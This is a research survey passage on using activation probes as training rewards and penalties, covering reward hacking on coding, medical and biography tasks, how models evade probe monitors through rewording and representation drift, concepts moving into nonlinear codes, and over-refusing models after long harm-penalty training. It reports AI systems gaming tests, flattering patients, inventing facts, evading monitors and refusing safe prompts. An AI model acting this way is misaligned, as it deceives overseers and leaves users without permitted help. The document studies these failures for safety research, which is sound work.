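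As a control, they steered the same model along the direction of another correctness probe, which they had fitted at words such as "perfect" and had not used as a reward. This direction was nearly at a right angle to the first (cosine 0.038). On 100 puzzles, steering along it at length 1 scored 1.5 points lower than steering along a random direction. That differs from +8.3 by only about 1.2 standard errors, and even without steering, the same model scored 23.7% in one test and 27.8% in the other. The difference is therefore compatible with chance. A larger test would be worthwhile, because a change in how the model uses the first probe's direction would mean that even a detached reward can affect more than the wording.

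### Combining the probe with the exact check

Multiplying the probe's score by the program's score prevents most of the failure:

r = program's score × probe's score

A wrong equation can now receive a reward of at most 0.1, however convincing the reasoning looks. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the supervised model with this reward and tested it on 500 puzzles with 16 replies each. The first answer in each reply was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training with the program's score alone. The difference is not statistically significant when they count only one reply per puzzle (p ≈ 0.18).

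The formula still rewards style among correct answers. It can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one, because a correct equation with a probe score of 0.08 gets 0.08 while a wrong one with a score of 0.95 gets 0.095. Giving wrong equations no credit would fix the ranking problem. Similarly, *StructReward* (2026) counts its reward for reasoning steps only when the final answer is correct. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) reported 45.65% accuracy when they rewarded good reasoning only if the answer was correct, and 39.13% when they added the reasoning and answer scores. But the difference is three of 46 test problems, and a language model judged correctness.

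Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe to select training samples. The model wrote eight replies to each puzzle, and the update used only the four with the highest probe scores, with the program's score still as the reward. A wrong reply with a high probe score is likely to be among the four and gets a lower reward than any correct reply, so training discourages the probe's false positives. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly better than 58.3%. They also report that the average number of answers per reply fell from 1.83 to 0.91, but this count depends on the same flawed evaluation. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of the replies contained no answer.

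*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to rate reasoning steps and found a clearer advantage for selection. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers alone gave an average accuracy of 49.9% on five benchmarks. Adding the ratings to the reward lowered this to 47.3%, and the trained model wrote long, repetitive solutions to earn higher ratings. Using the ratings only to choose which solutions to train on gave 51.7%.

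Another design would use the probe only in the baseline, replacing the average reward of the other answers with their average probe score. An answer's own probe score would then not affect its advantage, so the model would gain nothing by raising it. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but did not run the experiment. Their results do not establish their conclusion that outcomes improve as a probe provides less "gradient signal". The only large difference in accuracy is between training on the probe's score alone and training that also uses the exact check. Multiplication and selection both depend on that check, so neither can be used for a property that only the probe can measure.

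## Penalizing reward hacking with a probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy's exact check helped because their model could not tamper with it. Many checks have loopholes, and reinforcement learning can teach a model reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might interfere with the tests instead of solving the problem. Wong and colleagues mention a suspected case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

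This experiment tested whether a probe can prevent reward hacking. The flawed reward stays in place, and the model loses points whenever the probe flags a reply. The probe reads the activations of the model being trained, but its score is detached, so no gradient flows through it.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. They turned off its written reasoning and never prompted or trained it to cheat.

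| Task | Intended reward | Loophole | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3.0 for passing all tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | A reply can replace the test function | To pass its own tests with wrong code |
| Medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | To confirm patients' wrong guesses |
| Short biographies | Points for detail, accuracy and quality | Detail counts double | To invent facts |

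In the last two tasks, the model could earn more reward without hacking. A correct diagnosis earns twice as much as a wrong one that pleases the patient, and true details would earn more than invented ones. Yet when the model was trained on biographies without a monitor, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while the share of supported claims fell from 23% to 11%.

Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, using 16 replies to each of 16 prompts per step, for 400 steps in the first two tasks and 200 in the third. They ran every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data. They count a programming run as hacked if hacks outnumber correct solutions at some step, or if the share of correct solutions falls below half its original level. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems counted as hacked.

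### The probe and its threshold

The probe applies a small neural network to the activation at each token and uses attention to combine the results into one score between 0 and 1. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that simpler probes, which read the average or last activation, were sensitive to reply length and became easy to evade as replies grew longer.

For the programming task, they fitted the probe to general examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, none of which involved the loophole. They tried probes at five layers and chose layer 22 of 36. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of the harmless examples in its validation data. The model loses 3.0 points for each flagged reply, the same amount it earns for a correct solution.

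The probe worked less well on programs. Its AUROC was 0.84, and at the chosen threshold of 0.48 it flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of other replies. About half of all hacks would have gone unpenalized even before the model learned to evade the probe.

### Semantic evasion came first

In most runs with this penalty, the model still learned to hack, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model. To separate semantic evasion from representation drift, Wong and colleagues ran the replies from training through both the original model and the current one.

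In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe would also have missed on the original model. The activations shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behavior. This drift therefore can't explain how hacking became dominant, though it later made the hacks harder to detect. Testing only the finished model would reveal both kinds of evasion but wouldn't show which came first.

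The drift was concentrated near the probe. Wong and colleagues had similar probes for other layers, which they did not use in training. Scores fell clearly at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, did not change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

They also fitted an in-domain probe to examples of the hack itself, taken from three unmonitored runs that had learned to hack. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out replies. They then used it as a penalty with the same three seeds and seven new ones. The table gives the average drift on the probe's scale from 0 to 1.

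| Probe and runs | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| In-domain probe, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| In-domain probe, seeds that supplied its data | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The in-domain probe suppressed hacking with both sets of seeds, and none of the three reruns hacked. But the activations drifted at least as much with new seeds as they had with the ordinary probe. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match its target extremely closely to prevent evasion entirely. Such a close match would rarely be practical, because a developer would have to let each run go wrong once and then repeat it.

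I would be natural to expect a smaller effect from a change in the order of the problems, and three reruns are not many.

A probe that rarely flags anything also creates little training pressure to lower its score, so it would help to know how often each probe flagged something. The runs with the in-domain probe apparently used an easier set of problems, some of which were also a source of the probe's training data. The two larger drift figures may therefore not be directly comparable.

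### An earlier, more hopeful result

In December 2025, the same researchers published a forum report on the programming task. A probe penalty kept each of the three runs to at most three hacks, even though the probe classified only about 80% of replies correctly during training.

The later failures do not contradict this. The earlier probe was a simple logistic regression, but the researchers fitted it to examples of the hack, and in-domain probes suppressed hacking in both studies. The earlier runs were also half as long. The forum report did not separate drift from changes in the replies, so the activations may have drifted there too without anyone noticing.

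A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), still reported that the best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. By November 2026, after running more seeds and longer training runs, Wong and colleagues concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

### Why random errors are harder to exploit

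Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real probe and a language-model judge, which were 76% and 86% accurate before training.

Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks. One misses hacks at random. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, or 0.5 after the penalty, so its average reward is

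0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

and rewording it does not help. The other monitor always misses one particular kind of hack, which makes up a tenth of the total. That kind earns 3.5 points every time, so training makes it more common until the monitor catches almost nothing.

Against random errors, honest work can pay better. When hacking usually breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the problems. If the monitor also penalizes a tenth of all honest attempts, trying to solve a problem earns on average

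0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

which matches the figure that Wong and colleagues give. The table extends the calculation to the other monitors, using their error rates before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other replies flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
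| Ordinary probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

With the ordinary probe, hacking earned more reward than not hacking from the start. The probe therefore failed partly because of its low recall (the share of hacks it catches), and it could have failed without any evasion. But the 70% monitor gave hacking an equally large initial advantage, while the judge gave it almost none. If only these initial rates mattered, the judge should have done much better than the 70% monitor, but it didn't. This supports the view that patterns in the real monitors' errors made them worse during training.

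The judge, a much larger Qwen model, read only the text, so the model being trained could evade it only by changing its replies. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge. These hacks were slightly more likely to escape detection, although this and similar features each correlated only weakly with the judge's errors.

Different judges can also share weaknesses. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in training. A second monitor is therefore a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes.

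### Penalty strength and easier problems

The same calculation shows how the strength of the penalty matters. Let s be the share of problems the model solves, r the share of hacks that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, and k the penalty as a multiple of the 3.0 points for a correct solution. Trying pays better than hacking if

k(r − f) > 1 − s

With s = 0.35, the right side is 0.65. For the ordinary probe, the left side is 0.41 at normal penalty strength, 0.21 at half strength and 0.83 at double strength, so only the strongest penalty removes the incentive to hack. This assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same, but evasion changes them.

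The experiments roughly follow this pattern. Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Larger relative penalties went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65), and weak ones did not reduce it. But larger penalties also went with more negative drift, though the correlation was only −0.24, so penalty size accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift.

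Very strong penalties could also make training collapse. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and set to double strength, 40% of the runs ended with the model giving only wrong replies. Many of these replies were short, valid programs that did nothing to solve the problem. Nearly every reply lost some points, so a useless reply with a low probe score could get a higher reward than a serious attempt that failed. Among the collapsed runs that were trained against a probe, drift averaged −0.62.

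Screening, an alternative to penalizing flagged replies, leaves them out of the update. With probes, screening produced no drift, which makes sense because two equally wrong replies no longer receive different rewards when the probe flags only one of them. But some runs still learned hacks that the probe missed. Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack, but not failed attempts at hacking or correct solutions that also replaced the tests, and these sustained the hacking behavior.

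Training on easier problems reduced reward hacking with or without a monitor. The original model solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of the easier set. Without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easier set learned to hack, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average than on the standard set. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

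The inequality suggests this is because raising s lowers the reward advantage that a monitor has to overcome. The average also obscures the hardest problems, which matter because GRPO compares replies to the same problem. If the model never solves a problem, s is 0, and at normal penalty strength no monitor can give honest failure a higher reward than hacking.

### Improved designs

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, used screening with the probes, and chose a more capable judge.

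On medical questions, the original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The new design lowered it by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. The probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65. At the new threshold it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers but also 48% of non-sycophantic ones, so screening discarded a lot of good training data. Choosing the threshold also required labeled examples from the task.

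On biographies, the redesigned probe lowered hacking by only 9 points, while the redesigned judge lowered it by 86. The probe caught 68% of hacks in a test before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Removing the easier examples or the screening would have improved the result slightly, so the recommendations do not work equally well everywhere.

### When hacking disappears but drift continues

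One programming run shows why a low hacking rate is not enough. Its probe had a low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of the replies. The model never learned to hack, so all of these were false alarms. Over 400 steps, the share of flagged replies fell almost to zero, and drift reached about −0.2.

The probe became more accurate on the replies from this run because it stopped flagging honest work. But when Wong and colleagues used the trained model to process a fixed set of hacks from other runs, the probe caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. A developer looking only at hacking and false alarms would have considered the run a complete success. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks.

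### Can a detached score move activations?

There is a good argument that a detached score should not cause representation evasion. One could rotate every activation h in the residual stream with a matrix A and adjust the later weights to undo the rotation wherever they read from the stream. The model would assign every text the same probability as before, but a linear probe would compute w·Ah + b instead of w·h + b. Many models can therefore behave identically but receive different probe scores.

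The policy-gradient term, E[ρ(z)∇log π(τ)], cannot favor one of these models over another, because a small rotation of this kind leaves log π unchanged for every text, so the gradient has no component in that direction. An attached score would add a term that directly rewards the rotation.

The usual counterargument is that each training update changes the activations as a side effect, and if a change happens to lower the scores of hacks, those hacks earn more reward and become more common. But all replies in a batch come from the same weights, so the algorithm never compares two sets of activations for the same text. It can reinforce the change only if the updates that make low-scoring replies more likely also move the activations further in the same direction. They might, since the activations at layer 22 help determine the words that follow. Pushing the model toward low-scoring replies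 could change those activations in ways that also lower the scores of hacks.

Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach representation evasion. Their data clearly show that probe scores for the same text can fall substantially without any gradient through the probe. It is less clear whether the penalty caused the fall, because they give no drift figure for unmonitored runs. The model might come to represent hacking as normal once it hacks all the time. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose measure of drift Wong and colleagues adopted, had found drift in ordinary reinforcement learning without any probe penalty.

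Three results count against that explanation. Drift also occurred in runs where the model did not hack, it was concentrated near the monitored layer, and it was absent in screened runs, including those that learned to hack. The last comparison is imperfect because hacks that survive screening already have low scores, so their scores have less room to fall. Still, the penalty probably contributed to the drift, though the mechanism is unknown.

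Fel and colleagues ran an experiment with a better control, training Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which a forbidden file contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, while probe penalties soon suppressed it. The researchers then ran each trained model on the same set of replies. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients had passed through its score during training, but only to 0.87–0.90 in the other variants.

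One of those variants used a separate frozen model as the reader, so a shift in the trained model's activations could not have raised the reward. Accuracy still fell about as much as it did when the current model supplied a detached score. Most of the smaller decline in this experiment therefore seems to have been a side effect of training. The puzzle also put less pressure on the probe than the programming task did, because the model learned to solve nearly every puzzle honestly and the penalty shrank as the rewards within a group became more equal.

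Detached penalties can also keep working over longer runs. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, a fixed monitor that reads a sequence of activations held reward hacking near zero even when training lasted twice as long as planned. Repeating Wong and colleagues' runs with a frozen copy as the reader, and measuring drift in the trained model, would be a direct way to settle the causal question. Any drift that remained could not be a response to rewards for shifted activations.

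## Where a concept goes when its probe becomes a training target

When a probe stops detecting a property, the model may have lost the information or may still hold it in a form the probe can't read. Wong and colleagues measured how far probe scores drifted, but not what happened to the information. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire studied that question in image classifiers, in toy networks small enough to analyze mathematically, and in language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They use "concept" to mean a property that a probe can read, such as harmfulness or the background of a photograph.

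### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Suppose a company trains a model to score résumés and doesn't want gender to affect the scores. It could penalize expression, by training the model to produce text or activations that contain less information about gender. Or it could penalize reliance, by training the model to give the same score when only the applicant's gender changes, though the model may still recognize that gender.

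Sometimes a developer wants a model to rely on a concept without expressing it. For example, a model has to recognize a harmful request in order to refuse it, but its answer should not express harm. The penalties on toxicity, dishonesty and reward hacking in the earlier experiments all target expression, which an outside judge can often measure by reading the output. Reliance is harder to observe, since a judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the model's score depends on it.

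Fel and colleagues therefore measure reliance inside the model. Let s(h) be the score that the later layers compute from an activation h, and let v be a direction of length 1 along which activations change with gender. The simplest measure is the slope of the score in that direction:

ν = v·∇s(h)

total loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

If the score is 3h₁ + 2h₂ and gender changes only h₂, then ν is 2. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the weight on h₂ to zero, which does not change the activation or any probe on it. Another measure replaces the résumé's coordinate along v with another applicant's and penalizes the change in the score. Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear score on fixed activations, all their measures lead to the same solutions whenever some solution performs the task as well as possible without using the concept. The choice of measure matters more when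 training can also change the activations.

### Five levels of monitoring

"The probe still works" can mean several things, so Fel and colleagues distinguish five tests, each of which changes more of the original monitor.

| Level | Monitor after training | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original linear probe, unchanged | The existing monitor still works |
| 2 | New linear probe, same layer | The concept is still linearly readable there |
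| 3 | New nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer still contains the information in some form |
| 4 | New probe, different layer | The information is available elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | Separate model reading the input or output | The text or image shows the concept |

The last test tells a developer nothing about the trained model's activations. The others help to locate the information.

### Birds and backgrounds

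The main image experiment again uses the land birds and water birds whose backgrounds always matched them in the training photographs. This time, Fel and colleagues trained the image model itself, the general-purpose DINOv2, as well as the classifier on top of it. They trained on 2,066 birds and tested on images that showed each bird on both backgrounds.

Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Reliance penalties at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the measure. The penalties needed no class-labeled examples of birds on the "wrong" background, but they needed a background direction, which the researchers computed from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and recomputed every 100 training steps.

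The original direction still detected the background almost perfectly under some penalties, but fell close to chance under the most accurate ones. This could happen in three ways.

The encoding of the background can move to a new direction. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalized direction fixed, the classifier stopped using the background along that direction, but the earlier layers began to encode it along another. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept up with the change. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back between updates.

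The background can also become harder to find by any method. One of the penalties multiplies the slope by the activation's coordinate along the background direction:

ν = (v·∇s(h)) × (v·h)

If the slope is 0.5 and the coordinate is 2, their product is 1. Training can lower it to 0.1 by reducing the slope to 0.05, so that the classifier depends much less on the background, or by reducing the coordinate to 0.2, so that the earlier layers encode less of it. When the researchers blocked the gradient through the coordinate, the background stayed readable. As they gradually let through a larger fraction of this gradient, the original probe suddenly failed at a critical fraction, which was lower for stronger penalties.

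Fel and colleagues call this erasure, but it can be incomplete. In a DINOv2 run they followed in detail, the original direction fell to near chance at reading background information, while new linear and nonlinear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98.

The remaining possibility is that the concept persists in a nonlinear pattern. This happened when the researchers applied LEACE, an existing method for removing concepts, at layer 9. LEACE changes the activations so that both backgrounds have the same average. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and that of a refitted linear probe to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. At layer 9, the reliance penalties left the original probe's AUROC at 0.98 or better, and they raised worst-group accuracy to between 85.9% and 93.8%. A network can therefore encode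 a concept in a form that linear probes cannot read, but in this experiment LEACE caused that and the penalties did not.

### What sets the speed of the move

A two-layer linear model shows why a concept moves so easily. Fel and colleagues analyze the case where a projection completely removes one direction from the activation, which is roughly what a very strong penalty would do. A version with two inputs is enough to show the steps.

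Let c stand for the bird and b for the background. They are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the target is y = c + b. The first layer computes the activation (c, b), and the second layer, called the head, adds the two coordinates. The prediction is perfect, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Now a projection hides the second coordinate from the head:

1. The prediction drops to c, so the error (prediction minus target) is −b. It is now correlated with the background.
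2. Gradient descent changes the first layer to reduce this error. The second coordinate receives no gradient, because the head can't see it, so b stays encoded there as before.
3. The first coordinate does receive a gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes it from c to c + 0.1b.
4. The error is now −0.9b, so the next step adds 0.09b, and the process continues.

If the head stays fixed, the share of b that the prediction has recovered after n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% after 5 steps, 65% after 10 and more than 99% after 50. In general, the first step restores

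η‖Pu‖²β

where η is the learning rate, u contains the head's weights, Pu is the part of u that the projection leaves in place, and β is the weight of b in the best linear prediction. Doubling Pu makes the move four times as fast, because the gradient reaching the first layer doubles and the head also reads the result twice as strongly. The model can't avoid having a large Pu, since it reads the bird through the same weights.

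The move therefore starts at full speed, even if the projection removed the background perfectly. It slows only as the prediction recovers and the error shrinks. This is an example of working against gradient descent, which Goodfire blames for the failure of many such methods.

The projection has to be updated faster than this regrowth happens. In the example, the prediction would have recovered 10% of the background by the time of an update if updates came after every step, and practically all of it if they came every 50 steps. Each update also creates a new error, which restarts the process. The right interval depends on the learning rate, which explains how updating every 50 steps could be frequent enough for DINOv2, whose learning rate was only one millionth.

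Updates can also weaken the intended signal, c. After five steps, the activation in the example is (c + 0.41b, b), so the background now lies along the direction (0.41, 1). Projecting out that direction removes b, but the direction overlaps with the coordinate that carries c, so the head's prediction falls to about 0.5c until the head adapts. If the two inputs are strongly correlated, stopping early can help instead, because the model first compensates for much of the lost b by relying more on c.

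### A code in the product of two coordinates

A network with nonlinear layers has another option. Let b be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let c be some unrelated feature that is +1 or −1 equally often. Suppose that a layer stores the activation (c, bc):

| Background | c = +1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Land | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both backgrounds have the average activation (0, 0). A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant k gives the two water activations scores of k + (w₁ + w₂) and k − (w₁ + w₂), and the two land activations scores of k + (w₁ − w₂) and k − (w₁ − w₂). Both pairs of scores are symmetric about k, so every linear probe gives the two backgrounds the same average score and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But multiplying the two coordinates gives b exactly.

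The next layer can also recover the background. A ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLUs can compute |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 for water and 0 for land, so a linear probe works again after this layer. Something similar probably happened in DINOv2 after LEACE. The two backgrounds had the same average activation at layer 9, but their activations spread in different directions, like the two diagonals in the table.

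ReLU layers produce such codes almost automatically. For any two numbers a and b,

ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b) = b + ab/max(|a|, |b|)

A linear erasure removes the first term and leaves the second, which has the sign of the product. In an untrained toy network with the linear trace of the unwanted input removed, a nonlinear probe could still predict about 94% of that input's variation. The linear move usually comes first because the later layers haven't learned to decode the remaining code, so it is of little use to the model at first.

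Fel and colleagues tested whether repeated refitting makes the network learn to use the code. In one run of a small residual network, they refitted the projection at different intervals. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted input and 65.2% without it.

| Refitting interval | Variation a linear probe predicts | Accuracy right after a new projection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 90–93% | about 50% |
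| 10 steps or fewer | at most 1.4% | 80% |

With slow refitting, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time, and removing that encoding also damaged the intended features. With fast refitting, the network used the unwanted input almost as well as before, but a linear probe could no longer find the input, while a nonlinear probe predicted 99% of its variation. When the researchers removed the nonlinear layer after the projection, the network could not decode the product and its accuracy fell to chance.

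The boundary between 10 and 20 steps does not hold for every network. In a similar network that Fel and colleagues trained with five random seeds, refitting every 20 steps also led to the nonlinear code, after about 600 steps. Refitting too slowly lets a concept return in linear form, but refitting too fast may push it into a form that is harder to monitor. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* raises the same concern about retraining a probe every 100 steps. In the toy network, though, the projection removes the entire linear trace of the input, and the task keeps rewarding the network for using that input. When a language model is instead penalized on its probe score, some of the concept's linear trace may remain, and the task may not reward the model for using the concept.

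### Three ways to use a score against reward hacking

The language-model experiments compare an attached score, a detached score and a frozen reader under similar conditions. In the number puzzle from the previous section, the prompt gave Qwen3.5-9B only a range containing the target, while a forbidden file gave the exact number. The model earned 1 point for solving the puzzle on the first attempt and slightly less for solving it on a later one, whether or not it had opened the file.

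Fel and colleagues subtracted a probe score from this reward. They took each attempt's highest score at any token and compared it with those of the other attempts at the same puzzle. They obtained one probe direction by training a logistic probe on the model's own permitted and forbidden file requests. The other was a difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to programming tasks, which came from Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a project that built probes to detect such cheating.

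The trained models were also given chess puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess. The original model opened the file in 30% of its attempts and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. The last two columns of the table show how accurately probes detected forbidden requests in a fixed set of attempts at the number puzzle.

| Training | Honest solutions, numbers | File opened, chess | Honest solutions, chess | Original probe | Refitted probe |
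|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 0% | 99% | 1% | – | – |
| Attached score | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Detached score, current model | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Detached score, frozen reader | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

All three methods nearly eliminated use of the forbidden file in the number puzzle within about ten updates. Subtracting a score along a random direction had no such effect, and discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The probe's signal was evidently useful, and whether gradients passed through the probe made little difference to behavior.

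The original monitor's accuracy fell almost to chance with the attached score. A refitted linear probe still detected forbidden requests almost perfectly, so the concept had moved but not disappeared. Because accuracy depends on the cutoff, part of the original monitor's fall might come from a common shift in scores that a new cutoff would correct.

The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could get full marks honestly by noticing this pattern, without opening the file. This easy alternative helps explain why the puzzle put less pressure on the probe than Wong and colleagues' programming tasks did.

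The frozen reader's advantage in chess is also hard to interpret, because Fel and colleagues describe the reader inconsistently. They identify it as Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model than the one they trained, but elsewhere call it a frozen copy of the base model. If it was the larger model, its richer representations, rather than freezing, could explain the better result. Using a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B as the reader would separate the two explanations.

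### Harmfulness at the same level of ability

In the number puzzle, the model also had a reward for solving the task, but in the harmfulness experiment the probe's score is the whole reward. Fel and colleagues used the models and prompts from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* and compared that paper's attached, continuously updated probe with detached rewards. The detached rewards came from a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, which they either refitted on the current model after every update or kept on a frozen copy of the original model.

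Each token's penalty was the sum of the harm scores from that token onward, with later scores counting less, so a word became less likely in contexts where harmful text soon followed it. Horizons of 1 to 10 tokens worked best. With a horizon of 100 tokens, answers that began with a forced compliant opening stayed much more harmful, because the penalty was spread over too much of the text.

For each method, the researchers chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. The table shows results on harmful and safe prompts not used in this selection. Harmfulness is again the StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, and ability is relative to the original model.

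| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Ability | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 0.73 | 91% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, updated probe, attached | 0.21 | 91% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, refitted means, detached | 0.01 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, frozen reader | 0.01 | 67% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama, none | 0.72 | 89% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama, updated probe, attached | 0.30 | 86% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
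| Llama, refitted means, detached | 0.02 | 73% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama, frozen reader | 0.03 | 81% | 1.04 | 0.85 |

The frozen reader produced much less harmful models with nearly the same benchmark performance, and the original probe still worked. But on Mistral, the frozen reader's model left a third of the safe prompts unanswered, compared with 9% for the attached probe's model. On Llama, the difference was only 5 points. At least on Mistral, then, choosing between the two methods means trading off reducing harm against answering safe prompts.

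Attached training could also reach low harmfulness, but then the models answered too few safe prompts to meet the requirement. After 50 updates at its original strength, the updated probe lowered harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07 on the prompts used for selection, but the models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe ones. Libon and colleagues found few refusals in their own models, but they counted refusals and did not require a minimum share of answered prompts.

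Freezing the reader seems to have contributed little, since the detached reward worked about as well when the researchers refitted it on the current model. Two other differences between the methods matter more, and further tests help separate their effects.

The choice of direction is one factor. When Fel and colleagues used the scores of linear probes on the frozen copy as rewards, the models remained much more vulnerable to a compliant opening than when the reward used the difference of means. Their harmfulness after such an opening was at least 0.31 with the probes, compared with 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama with the difference of means. A reward based on a good detector can evidently be less effective than one based on the direction in which the content changes.

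The other is the gradient through the activations. In a separate test, the researchers started with a loss that used a frozen reader and added an attached score from the original probe. Without the attached score, that probe's AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral and 0.84 on Llama. With it, the figures were only 0.67 and 0.74. Since only the attached term was new, this is the clearest evidence that such gradients damage the original monitor. When the researchers used a probe's score as a detached reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

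The concept's movement alone does not explain the damage. With the frozen reader, the difference of means on Mistral rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. With an attached probe, it rotated by up to 62 degrees and the probe failed. A probe can keep working as long as harmful and safe activations still fall on different sides of its boundary, even if the difference between their averages has changed direction.

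### Longer training moves the problem into the text

The researchers continued some runs well beyond 50 updates. After 400 updates with an attached probe, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without any harm penalty. They found no sign of the product code from the toy network, even though the earlier, shorter runs had included probes refitted after every update.

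With the frozen reader, the original probe still worked after 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, with an AUROC of about 0.85 on both. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but the answers had become useless. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral wrote that it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activities. Answers to harmful prompts grew to the maximum length and consisted of moralizing or repeated refusals. The models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts.

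Training can raise a frozen reader's reward only by changing the text, and here it changed the text far too much. Libon and colleagues' method also ruined the text in long runs, producing strings of fragments, so the frozen reader was no worse in this respect. A developer would not have noticed the problem from the probe or the harmfulness score. The KL penalty did not prevent it, and Fel and colleagues suggest that a developer needs a tighter limit on length or on divergence from the original model.

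### Sycophancy, scale and commercial interests

For sycophancy, Fel and colleagues penalized reliance on the concept instead of its expression. They trained OLMo 3, an open model, with DPO on answer pairs that made it more likely to give in when a user disputed a correct answer. A language-model judge rated fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, so filtering the data helped little. They had more success penalizing how much the preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction, which kept the tendency to give in near its level before DPO and preserved almost all the benchmark gains. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe still had a perfect AUROC.

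These models are still small by current standards. The harmfulness experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and one random seed per setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Fel and colleagues say it is unknown whether monitoring would still work as well in the largest models and longest training runs. They also don't claim their three routes are the only ones. A model might spread a concept over several layers or token positions, or store it in combinations of more than two features, and each would need a different monitor.
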